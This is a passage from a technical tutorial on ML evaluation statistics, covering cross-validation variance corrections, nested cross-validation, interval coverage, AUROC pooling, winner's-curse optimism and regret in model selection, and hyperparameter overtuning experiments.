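The theorem rules out only formulas that are unbiased for every model and every population, so other formulas can still be good approximations in particular cases. O'Connell and Speiser show that the effect of the training data on the variance vanishes in large samples when a model is trained to minimise the same smooth loss used to evaluate it. In large samples, the simple standard error is therefore about right for logistic regression scored by log loss. The argument does not extend to AUROC, or to most scores that the model was not trained to optimise.

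### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

A common shortcut is to take the standard deviation of the k fold scores and divide it by √k. Correlation makes this too small in two ways. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, and averaging them cancels less noise. If the correlation between any two fold scores is ρ, the true variance of their average is larger than the shortcut's by a known factor. The shortcut multiplies the observed variance of the fold scores by 1/k, and the right multiplier is

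1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ)

In 2003 Nadeau and Bengio proposed setting ρ to the share of the data in the test set. The second term then becomes the number of test cases divided by the number of training cases. With 5 folds, ρ is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.20. The variance grows by a factor of 2.25 and the standard error by 1.5.

Suppose the accuracies on the five folds are 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. Their mean is 80% and their standard deviation is 7.9 points. The shortcut gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of 73% to 87%. The corrected standard error is 5.3 points. With only five scores, the multiplier should come from the t distribution (2.78 instead of 1.96), so the corrected interval is 65% to 95%.

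Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits, in which the test sets overlap. If each split tests on 20% of the cases, two test sets share a fifth of their cases on average, which by itself produces a correlation of 0.2. O'Connell and Speiser prove that the correction is accurate for large samples when the training data add nothing to the variance, but can otherwise be too large or too small. In k-fold cross-validation the test sets never overlap, so the fold scores would be independent if the training data had no effect, and the correction would make the interval 1.5 times too wide. The factor of 1.5 is therefore a safety margin with no guarantee of being the right size.

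### What the score estimates

Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, the cross-validation score is independent of the final model's true error once the input variables are fixed. This is because the true error depends on the fitted coefficients, the score depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line), and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. A good score is therefore no evidence that this particular fit turned out better than usual. A score from another dataset with the same inputs and newly drawn outcomes would estimate the model's error equally well. The score is a better estimate of learning-procedure performance, the average performance of the models that the procedure would produce.

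The proof covers only ordinary linear regression. In simulations with logistic regression, the cross-validation score tracked the final model's error, but weakly. The distinction between that error and the average error of models trained on different samples matters most when the number of input variables is a sizeable fraction of the number of cases. The two are nearly equal when there are few variables and many cases.

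### Intervals that are too narrow

Bates and colleagues also measured how often the ordinary interval, which treats all n test results as independent, contains the true error rate. Their main example had 90 cases and 1,000 input variables, only four of which mattered. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty that drops most variables. Intervals meant to miss the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

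Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures the error of cross-validation directly:

1. Set one of ten folds aside and run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine.
2. Train a model on all nine folds and score it on the tenth.
3. Square the difference between the two scores. On average this equals the squared error of cross-validation plus the sampling variance of the score on the tenth fold.
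4. Subtract that sampling variance, which is easy to estimate because the model has never seen the tenth fold.
5. Repeat for every fold and for 200 random divisions of the data, and average.

(The more common procedure of the same name uses the inner loop to tune hyperparameters, as a guard against tuning bias.)

The table shows how often intervals with an intended miss rate of 10% missed the final model's error rate in further simulations. In the last row, the input variables were correlated with each other.

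| Cases | Input variables | Ordinary interval missed | Nested interval missed | Nested width relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (harder task) | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 20 (easier task) | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 30% | 13% | 1.80 |

A single split, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, gave intervals about 2.2 times as wide as the ordinary cross-validation intervals. The nested intervals were 20% to 45% narrower than those from the single split, so cross-validation still has an advantage when its uncertainty is properly accounted for. The nested method needs a lot of computation, since 200 repetitions with ten folds mean training 20,000 models.

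### Thirteen methods on nineteen problems

Bates and colleagues' simulations used only linear and logistic models. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 interval methods on ten classification and nine regression problems, using decision trees and random forests as well as linear models. They drew 500 datasets for each setting, with sizes from 100 to 10,000 cases when the method ran fast enough, and computed the true error from 100,000 further cases. To get enough independent data, they took one problem from a physics simulation with 11 million rows, and for seven others they fine-tuned a language model on a real table and had it generate new rows.

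Five methods gave suitable intervals, but two of them had clear weaknesses. A single split with 90% of the cases for training was reliable, because its test results are independent, but its intervals were wide. The ordinary cross-validation interval was narrow, but its coverage was too low, and for decision trees the coverage fell as the number of folds rose.

The other three methods performed best. They were nested cross-validation, the corrected resampled-t interval and conservative-Z, the last two both by Nadeau and Bengio. The corrected resampled-t interval applies their correction to random splits, as they intended. Conservative-Z splits the data into two random halves, estimates the error separately in each, and uses the difference between the two estimates to measure their variance. The estimates are independent because the halves share no cases, but each uses only half the data, which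 makes the interval somewhat too wide.

| Dataset | Recommended method | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 cases | Nested cross-validation, 25 repetitions of 5 folds | 625 |
| Up to 100 cases | Conservative-Z, 25 pairs of halves with 10 splits each | 510 |
| Larger | Corrected resampled-t, 25 random 90/10 splits | 25 |
| Larger | Conservative-Z, 10 pairs of halves with 5 splits each | 105 |

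The intervals covered the final model's error and the recipe's average error about equally often, so the distinction that Bates and colleagues proved had little practical effect here. Every method failed on three regression problems with extreme outliers or highly correlated inputs, and the main comparison excludes those problems. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues did not test AUROC, though in principle the corrected resampled-t and conservative-Z intervals would work for it and the nested one would not. With only three repetitions, nested cross-validation did notably worse on neural networks, whose hyperparameters had been tuned within each fit.

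### Coverage on real datasets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured coverage for AUROC on 1,833 real datasets. Roth withheld half of each dataset, ran 5-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the resulting 95% interval contained the AUROC on the withheld half. Intervals based on the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by √5 contained it only 55% of the time. Using the t distribution raised coverage to 70%. In a second round with three repetitions of cross-validation, Roth left out the division by √5, and coverage was 87%.

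These figures understate the true coverage because the AUROC on the withheld half is also an estimate, based on as many test cases as the cross-validation score and about as noisy. The difference between two equally noisy estimates has a standard error √2 times that of either one, so an ideal 95% interval, extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, would contain the withheld result only 83% of the time.

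A rough calculation can correct for this effect. If the fold scores follow a bell curve and the two halves are equally noisy, the first interval's 55% implies that the true variance of the cross-validation score is 2.7 times the shortcut's estimate. This is close to the factor that Bates and colleagues found in their example. The same variance predicts 70% and 87% for the other two intervals, as Roth observed. The lower end of each range in the table assumes that the withheld half is less noisy, with a variance equal to the shortcut's estimate.

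| Interval from 5 fold scores | Contained the withheld result | Implied coverage of the true AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 × SD/√5 | 55% | 59% to 70% |
| 2.78 × SD/√5 | 70% | 74% to 83% |
| 1.96 × SD | 87% | 89% to 94% |

The usual interval is therefore much too narrow, though less so than 55% suggests. Roth describes the undivided version as still some 10 points short of its target, but it may be almost exactly right. (Roth calls it "Conservative-Z", but it is not Nadeau and Bengio's method.)

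Roth also found that coverage was 56% or 57% in every size band, from under 200 rows to over 5,000, and concluded that the problem is not confined to small samples. A noisy reference would help produce this pattern, because the noise in both halves shrinks at the same rate as datasets grow. In Bates and colleagues' simulations of linear regression with 20 inputs, however, the ordinary interval's coverage recovered at about 400 cases.

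Even a well-calibrated interval is wide when data are scarce. Roth cites a 2018 paper by Varoquaux reporting error bars of about ±10 percentage points for brain-imaging studies with 100 cases. At that sample size, the formula for independent cases already gives ±8 points when accuracy is 80%, and nearly ±10 when it is 50%.

### Bootstraps that retrain the model

The bootstrap in the previous section kept the model fixed and resampled the test cases. Other versions, which need no separate test set, train a new model on each resample. Frank Harrell's optimism-corrected bootstrap, which is popular in medical research, works as follows:

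1. Train a model on all the cases and score it on the same cases. This apparent score is too high.
2. Draw a resample, train a model on it, and score that model on both the resample and the original cases.
3. Take the difference between those two scores as the optimism.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times and subtract the average optimism from the apparent score.

If the apparent AUROC is 0.90 and the average optimism is 0.06, the corrected AUROC is 0.84. The .632+ bootstrap instead scores each model on the roughly 37% of cases that its resample omitted. These scores are pessimistic because each model trains on only about 63% of the distinct cases, so the method takes a weighted average of them and the apparent score. The apparent score gets less weight when the model overfits more.

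Both methods correct a single estimate, and computing a confidence interval takes more work. One approach repeats the correction inside each of 1,000 or more outer resamples, which took too much computation for Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues to run at the recommended size. None of the five bootstrap methods they tested was among the five methods they found suitable. One of the bootstrap methods requires training more than 30,000 models for a dataset of 500 cases.

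Running cross-validation inside a bootstrap can also produce unreliable intervals. Roth reran 5-fold cross-validation on 500 resamples of each dataset, and the intervals contained the withheld AUROC 67% of the time for logistic regression but only 22% for decision trees. Roth attributes this to the instability of trees, but duplicates are another likely cause. A resample contains many cases more than once, and unless all copies of a case are in the same fold, about 55% of test cases will have a copy in the training data. A decision tree can memorise those copies, which inflates its score and shifts the interval upward.

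### AUROC across folds

Accuracy is the same whether a team averages it over equal-sized folds or computes it from all the results at once, but AUROC can differ depending on whether the team averages the AUROCs of the individual folds or pools all the scores and computes one AUROC.

Pooling compares scores from different models, which may not be on the same scale. For example, a data set might have 50 positives and 50 negatives, and a useless model might give every case the prevalence in its training set. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each positive gets a score of 49/99, because removing it leaves 49 positives among the 99 training cases, and each negative gets 50/99. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the pooled AUROC is 0 when it should be 0.5. Stratified folds remove this particular distortion, because every training set then has the same prevalence.

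Averaging within folds compares only scores from the same model, but it ignores most positive-negative pairs. With 20 positives and 180 negatives in five stratified folds, each fold has 4 × 36 = 144 pairs, so the folds together use 720 of the 3,600 possible pairs. O'Connell and Speiser show that the unused pairs add noise that grows with the number of folds. Leave-pair-out cross-validation holds out one positive and one negative at a time, so it uses every pair and still compares only scores from the same model, but here it would require training 3,600 models. Average precision within folds is also biased upward when there are few positives, and each fold has only four.

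Some teams apply DeLong's formula to cross-validated scores. O'Connell and Speiser find that the formula then omits the variation from training, which can make the standard error too small or too large.

### More folds or more repetitions

According to O'Connell and Speiser, the variance of cross-validation in large samples does not depend on the number of folds. Overlap between training sets makes the results covary, but every case has the same total weight in training however many folds there are. Under further conditions that they consider typical, leave-one-out cross-validation has the smallest variance. They call it misleading to warn, as textbooks often do, that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets are nearly identical.

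Their large-sample result requires that the joint effects of several training cases be small. This is doubtful for a model such as a decision tree, whose prediction for one patient may depend on a few similar patients. A low variance also does not guarantee a good interval. For decision trees, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found that the ordinary interval had its lowest coverage with leave-one-out.

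Repeating cross-validation with new folds reduces only the noise from the random division. O'Connell and Speiser distinguish this split noise from the sampling variance, which comes from which cases happened to be in the dataset. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points from sampling and 2 points from splitting. The standard error is then 5.4 points for one run and 5.04 for the average of ten, and more repetitions cannot bring it below 5. A team that sees ten repetitions agree to within a point or two has learned little about how its score would change with new patients. Retraining with new seeds has the same limitation, since Bouthillier and colleagues found that resampling the data moved scores more than changing the starting weights did.

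Random splits are less efficient than folds. With 25 random splits that each test on 10% of the data, some cases are in the test set five times or more and about 7% never are. This uneven weighting raises the variance of the score by 36% compared with 10-fold cross-validation, according to O'Connell and Speiser's formula and leaving aside the effects of training, even though 10-fold cross-validation needs only ten models. The corrected resampled-t method, which uses such splits, therefore gives a dependable interval but a noisier score.

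### Comparing two similar algorithms

A team can also use cross-validation to compare two algorithms, by training and testing both on the same folds and computing an interval for the average difference in their losses. Pairing cancels much of the shared noise, as it does on a single test set. But Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the interval can be far too narrow when the algorithms are nearly the same, and that collecting more data does not fix this.

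A theorem from 2020 guarantees the ordinary cross-validation interval in large samples if the algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one training case hardly changes its losses. The target is the average error of the k models actually trained. What counts is relative stability:

r = n × γ / σ²

Here n is the number of training cases, γ measures how much the loss changes when one training case is replaced, and σ² is the variance of the expected loss across test cases. The guarantee applies if r shrinks towards zero as n grows. For a single algorithm, σ² stays roughly constant, so r usually shrinks. For a comparison of two algorithms, σ² is the variance of the difference between their losses, and it goes to zero as their predictions converge.

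Bayle and colleagues study the lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and a simpler relative, soft-thresholding. They compare two versions with slightly different penalties, λ and λ + δ. Soft-thresholding moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n, and sets it to zero if its size is below that threshold. The two versions therefore differ by δ/n when a coefficient is well above the threshold, and are both zero when it is below.

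If the true coefficient is zero, its estimate varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample, so the chance that it falls close enough to the threshold for one training case to move it across is about 1/√n. When that happens, the difference between the versions changes by about 1/n. Squaring that change and multiplying by its probability gives a γ of about 1/n^2.5. Since σ² shrinks as 1/n², r grows in proportion to √n. Each version on its own is stable, with r shrinking towards zero, so a team could check both algorithms separately, find nothing wrong, and still get an invalid interval for the difference between them.

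The proof concerns regression with squared error, on data with a true linear relationship, normal noise and independent inputs. Bayle and colleagues argue that failure under such favourable conditions makes the result stronger, although it does not establish how often classifiers are affected. They compare two settings of one tuning parameter, as a hyperparameter search does many times.

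## Why picking the highest of many scores misleads

A hyperparameter search scores many models and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if each score is right on average, the winner's score is too high on average, because a model is more likely to win when chance raises its score. The amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true performance is the selection optimism. Chance can also make a worse model outscore a better one, and the true performance lost this way is the selection regret.

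McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, draw the same distinction between optimism, which they call "selection-induced bias", and regret, which they call over-fitting in selection. A team can remove the optimism by scoring its winner again on fresh test cases, but if it chose a worse model, the regret remains.

### Equally good models

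Suppose K models all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each is scored on its own 200 random cases. The standard error is 2.5 points, so each score is 85% plus 2.5 points times a draw from a standard normal distribution. The highest score is 85% plus 2.5 points times the highest of the K draws. On average, then,

optimism = standard error × m(K)

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. With two draws, the higher one lies above their midpoint by half the distance between them. That distance averages 1.13, so m(2) is 0.56. Larger values of K need numerical integration.

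| Models | m(K) | Optimism with 200 cases | Optimism with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.2 points | 3.7 points |

If 20 models each have a true accuracy of 85%, the best score among them on 200 cases would therefore be almost 90%. This overestimate grows slowly with the number of models compared, and is only about twice as large for 1,000 models as for 10. Some analysts replace m(K) with √(2 ln K), but Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this gives 1.67 for four candidates, when the correct value is 1.03.

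As with the Wald interval, the normal approximation fails when accuracy is close to 100% and cases are few. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, scored small classifiers with true accuracies above 95% on eight cases each. A normal model predicted that the highest of eight scores would be 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points above the true accuracy, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

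Regret is zero in this example, since any of the equally good models is as good a choice as another.

### Models that differ in quality

Now suppose the models' true accuracies vary around their average with standard deviation t, and each score adds independent noise with standard error s. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), so the highest score exceeds the models' average true accuracy by √(t² + s²) × m(K) on average.

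Only part of that lead is real. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses the term reliability for the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, t²/(t² + s²). If quality and noise both follow bell curves, a model that scores x points above the average is truly better than average by the reliability times x, on average. Applying this to the winner gives

true gain = t² / √(t² + s²) × m(K)

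optimism = s² / √(t² + s²) × m(K)

A perfect measurement would always find the best model, which is t × m(K) above the average, so

regret = t × m(K) − true gain

With t = 1 point, s = 2 points and 20 models, the winner appears 4.2 points better than average but is actually 0.8 points better. With perfect measurement, the winner would be 1.9 points better than average. The table keeps 20 models and s = 2 points and varies only t, how much the models differ. Its figures are in points and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

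| Spread of true quality (t) | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Optimism | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Optimism is greatest when the models are identical and falls as they differ more. Regret is small at both extremes, because a wrong choice between similar models loses little performance, and very different models are easy to tell apart. Regret peaks when t is about 0.8 times s, where it is only 0.30 × s × m(K), less than a third of the optimism for identical models. The highest score can therefore be very misleading even when the chosen model is reasonably good.

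Comparing more models increases the true gain and the optimism in the same proportion. With t = 1 and s = 2, going from 20 to 100 models raises the winner's true lead from 0.8 to 1.1 points and its apparent lead from 4.2 to 5.6 points. This assumes that the extra models are as good on average as the first 20.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for any decision that ranks options by uncertain estimates. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the paper's figures for optimism, which a simulation error had made too low. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the optimism is 0.54 standard errors. When the true values are three standard errors apart, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time, and the optimism falls to 0.07 standard errors.

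Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They chose the best of four rewrites on a small sample of questions, then measured its lead over the group's average on that sample and on other questions. The formula predicts that the second lead divided by the first equals the reliability. Across nine settings and samples of 8 to 256 questions, the prediction was off by 0.064 on average. With 16 questions, the winner's lead on the other questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the sample.

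### The chance of choosing the better of two

For two models scored on the same cases, the chance that the better one wins depends on the true gap g and the paired standard error derived earlier. It is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below

g / √( (d − g²) / n )

where d is the disagreement rate and ties count as half a win. If the models are 2 points apart and disagree on 10% of cases, the standard error of the gap on 200 cases is 2.2 points. The ratio is 0.90, so the better model wins about 81% of the time. On 1,000 cases it wins about 98% of the time.

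Picking the better of two classifiers takes far less data than proving that they differ. With 200 cases, McNemar's test would find this 2-point gap significant only about 14% of the time. A team that takes the higher score picks the worse classifier in 19% of samples and loses 2 points each time, so its average regret is about 0.4 points.

### Candidates that share their errors

The formulas for K models assume independent sampling errors, but in a real search all candidates are usually scored on the same validation cases. The error they share cancels, as in a paired comparison, so only the unshared part of each model's error can affect the choice. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the unshared part has a standard error of s√(1 − ρ), which replaces s in the formulas.

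With t = 1, s = 2 and 20 models, a correlation of 0.6 between the models' sampling errors cuts the optimism from 3.3 points to 1.9 and the regret from 1.0 to 0.7. For models of similar accuracy, a team can calculate the standard deviation of the unshared part of the error as √(d/(2n)), where d is the rate at which two models disagree and n is the number of test cases. If 20 models with 85% accuracy disagree with each other on 10% of 200 cases, this is 1.6 points, and the highest score is 3.0 points too high on average, compared with 4.7 if the errors were independent. The shared part of the error still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

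Viakhirev and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing test questions by comparing eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro with a budget of 64 questions. When every configuration answered all 64, the winner's score was 3.5 points above its true accuracy, and its regret, the gap between its true accuracy and the best configuration's, was 0.4 points. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the winner's score was 21.4 points too high and its regret was 2.5 points. (Viakhirev and colleagues measure optimism from the best configuration's true accuracy, which gives 3.1 and 18.9 points.) Sharing helped because each configuration answered eight times as many questions, and because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions was common to all configurations and cancelled when they were compared.

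Ignoring the correlation between models' test scores can greatly overstate the optimism in the highest score. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied an automated search that picked models by their test accuracy. They used the ordinary standard error to calculate an upper limit of 1.30 points on the optimism, but measured 0.27 points. Part of the difference arises because they measured optimism relative to the test score of the model that validation data would have chosen.

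Similar candidates, such as the same network trained with neighbouring learning rates, also tend to have similar true accuracy. Their t is then small as well, so which one the search picks makes little difference to true accuracy.

### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior beliefs about how good the options are likely to be. In the bell-curve model this amounts to moving each score towards the average of all the candidates:

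shrunken score = average + reliability × (score − average)

With t = 1 and s = 2, the reliability is 0.2, so a winner that leads by 4.2 points has an expected true lead of about 0.8 points.

A team can estimate t², the variance of the candidates' true scores, by subtracting the variance of the unshared noise from the variance of the observed scores. If the scores of 20 models have a variance of 5 and the noise has a variance of 4, then t² is estimated as 1. But the variance of 20 scores is itself uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.6 here, so the estimate could easily have been 0 or 2.5. Hu and Tang also found that the estimate of reliability from any single run was imprecise, although shrinkage brought the winners' average lead on 16 questions to within 0.6 points of their lead on other questions, compared with 5.0 points before. A team can avoid the problem by using a fresh test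 set if one is available.

When all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the reported score but does not reduce regret, because it moves every score by the same proportion and keeps their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) concludes that the choice of correction depends on whether the aim is to estimate the winner's value or to choose a better winner.

### Whether to pick the top score

The top score is inflated, and *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data* argues that this can be a reason to choose a different model. It proposes a method that sometimes selects a model with a higher validation error over models with lower ones, and reports that in one domain the method consistently beat choosing the lowest error.

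If a team has no prior reason to favour any candidate and all the scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is the best choice, because a higher score means a higher expected true quality. This does not require a normal distribution. It also holds when the scores are counts of correct answers on equal numbers of independent cases, however the true accuracies are distributed.

Suppose 99 models have a true accuracy of 80%, one has 90%, and each is scored on 100 cases. The 90% model comes out on top only a little more than half the time, because some 80% model will often match or beat it by luck. Picking the top scorer is still the best a team can do from the scores alone, since the 90% model is more likely to be in first place than in any other single place.

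The model with the highest score may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Noise differs when a search stops testing some candidates early, or when a team compares accuracies from test sets of different sizes. Suppose model A gets 46 of 50 cases right (92%) and model B gets 900 of 1,000 right (90%), and that models of this kind average 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points. At 85% accuracy the standard errors are 5.0 and 1.1 points, so the reliabilities are 0.26 and 0.88. Multiplying each score's distance from the average by its reliability gives estimates of 86.8% for A and 89.4% for B, so B is the better choice.

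Picking the highest raw score favours the noisiest candidates. Arbuzov gives the example of ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder who knows its exact value makes the highest estimate only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when noise differs between options, picking the highest observed value can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal choice.

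### The one-standard-error rule

A team may also have a prior reason to favour simpler models, which are easier to explain and less prone to fit quirks of the training data. The one-standard-error rule, first proposed for choosing the size of decision trees, builds in this preference. The team subtracts one standard error from the best cross-validation score and chooses the simplest model that still scores above that threshold.

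Suppose the best model scores 86% on 200 validation cases and a simpler one scores 84%. The standard error of the best score is 2.5 points, so the one-standard-error rule selects the simpler model. But that is the standard error of a single score, and both models were scored on the same cases. If they disagree on 5% of cases, the standard error of the gap is only 1.6 points, less than the 2-point gap. *Parsimonious model selection using information theory* (2021) proposes a modified rule that uses the uncertainty in the difference between models, and here it would keep the complex one. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) found that, on nuclear physics data, the original rule selected models with far too few resonances, while the modified rule came close to the true number.

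The rule is less useful for prediction than its popularity suggests. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) tested it on regression problems, mostly with the lasso. The rule was often better at identifying which input variables mattered, but the model it chose often predicted worse than the one with the lowest cross-validation error. On two real datasets, the lowest-error model predicted better in 52% to 59% of random splits. The estimated standard error was also unreliable, sometimes more than double the true value and sometimes less than half of it.

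Hu and Tang's model gives a way to judge how large a head start the simpler model deserves. Suppose that, before seeing any scores, a team expects the complex model to be worse by c points on average, with a standard deviation of t. If the measured gap has standard error e, the team should choose the complex model only when its measured lead exceeds

c × e² / t²

With c = 0.5, t = 1 and a standard error e of 2 points, the required lead is 2 points, or one standard error. With four times as many test cases, e falls to 1 and the required lead falls to 0.5 points, but the one-standard-error rule still requires 1 point. With a quarter of the original number of cases, e rises to 4 and the required lead rises to 8 points, but the rule requires only 4. For a fixed prior belief, the rule is therefore too cautious on large samples and too lenient on small ones.

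Where no candidate is clearly simpler, *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) suggests choosing the one with the lowest estimated loss plus one standard error. For accuracy, that means the highest estimate minus one standard error. In the example above, this is 88.2% for A and 89.1% for B, so the rule also picks B. When all the standard errors are equal, it picks the candidate with the top score.

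More careful selection rules do not always give better results. Hu and Tang's systems repeatedly proposed rewrites of an instruction, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, which is a strong prior reason to favour the current version. Yet in a pre-registered study, neither a Bayesian threshold nor a second check on separate questions led to better final results than accepting whichever version scored highest.

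## Experiments on hyperparameter search

A simple way to measure selection optimism is to run a search on data whose features carry no information about the class. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated gene-expression studies with 40 patients, 20 in each of two classes, and 6,000 genes per patient. The gene values were random noise, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%.

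Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on at least 1,000 such datasets. The shrunken centroids method pulls each class's average gene profile towards the overall mean, then assigns a patient to the class with the closer average. They chose the strength of the pull by 10-fold cross-validation. The support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and they chose its two settings by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then measured the true error of each tuned classifier on 20,000 new cases.

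| Classifier | Average cross-validation error of the winning setting | Average true error | Datasets where the score was over 20 points too good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| SVM | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

In about a fifth of the datasets, the winning setting had an error below 30%, which would pass for a useful medical classifier.

The size of the bias agrees with the formula for equally good models. With 40 independent cases, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of 7.9 points, so the best of ten independent candidates would look 12.2 points too good, which matches the bias of shrunken centroids. The SVM's bias of 8.3 points corresponds to about four independent candidates. Its grid had far more settings, but neighbouring settings make mostly the same errors.

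### Nested cross-validation

Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and cross-validate the whole procedure:

1. Set aside one fold of the data.
2. Tune on the remaining cases, using a second cross-validation inside them, and train the winning setting on all of them.
3. Score the resulting model on the fold from step 1.
4. Repeat for every fold and average the scores.

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Stone had proposed this same procedure earlier, and credits Varma and Simon with showing how large the bias can be without it.

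On the noise data, nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias but gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%, which is 4.2 points too high. A likely cause is that Varma and Simon's outer loop left out one patient at a time, which biases each prediction towards the wrong class, as in the earlier example of a pooled AUROC of 0. They attribute the gap to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but on pure noise a classifier's true error is 50% at any sample size. In a second simulation, ten of the 6,000 genes really differed between the classes, and the nested estimate for the SVM was 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%.

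The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. A search over 500 configurations with 5-fold cross-validation trains 2,500 models, and wrapping it in five outer folds adds another 12,500. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* considers extending the nesting to the choice between classification methods, and describes this as extremely computationally intensive and hard to apply. Nested cross-validation also does not improve the choice of configuration. Each outer fold may select a different one, so the average score measures the tuning procedure rather than any single configuration.

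Nested cross-validation gives an unbiased score only if the inner loop contains every choice that used the labels. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, repeated the noise experiment at different sample sizes. When they selected features and tuned settings on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was still above 50% with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set each gave unbiased results at every size. Selecting features on all the data caused much more of the bias than tuning did.

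Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, and keep whichever gives the best score. This is informal hyperparameter tuning by hand, and people who do not recognise it as tuning leave it out of the evaluation loop.

### Better validation scores, worse models

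Since all the models in the noise experiments were equally bad, those experiments could measure optimism but not regret. Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied both in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 cases from an artificial problem with two input variables. On each dataset, an optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters of a kernel ridge regression classifier to minimise the 4-fold cross-validation error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the optimiser's first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the optimiser began to fit chance features of the sample.

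The size of the validation set also affects which settings are selected. When Cawley and Talbot fixed the training set and drew 100 validation sets of 64 cases each, the selected settings ranged from ones that made the model much too simple to ones that made it fit noise. With 256 validation cases, the selected settings clustered around the best one.

They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark problems, with 140 to 1,300 training cases each. The simple version has one scale setting shared by all the input variables, and the flexible version has a separate scale for each variable. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so a perfect search would never do worse with the flexible version. On 8 of the 13 problems, however, the flexible version had a better leave-one-out selection score and a worse test error. The largest gap was on a heart disease dataset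 with 13 input variables and 170 training cases:

| Version | Selection score (lower is better) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| One shared scale | 42.6 | 16.7% |
| One scale per variable | 37.0 | 22.8% |

The flexible version clearly won on only one problem, which had the most training cases.

Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias from a common shortcut, tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating with the settings fixed. The shortcut underestimated the error on all 13 problems, typically by about 0.2 percentage points and by as much as 1.2 points on a breast cancer dataset. The bias was far smaller than in Varma and Simon's experiment, since there were more cases and only two hyperparameters, but it was often as large as the difference between competing classifiers.

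Another shortcut, popular with users of these benchmarks, takes the median of the settings tuned on the first five training sets and applies it to all 100. It lowered the error on the heart dataset by 1.0 point. When Cawley and Talbot applied it to one of three equally good classifiers and evaluated the other two properly, the favoured one scored significantly better at the 5% level. Part of the advantage came from test cases also used for tuning. The advantage persisted in a simulation without this reuse, because the median of settings tuned on five datasets varies less than the settings a team could tune on one.

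### Measuring overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often real searches go past their best point. At any moment in a search, the front-runner is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the test error of the current front-runner minus the lowest test error of any front-runner up to that point. Consider a search with three front-runners:

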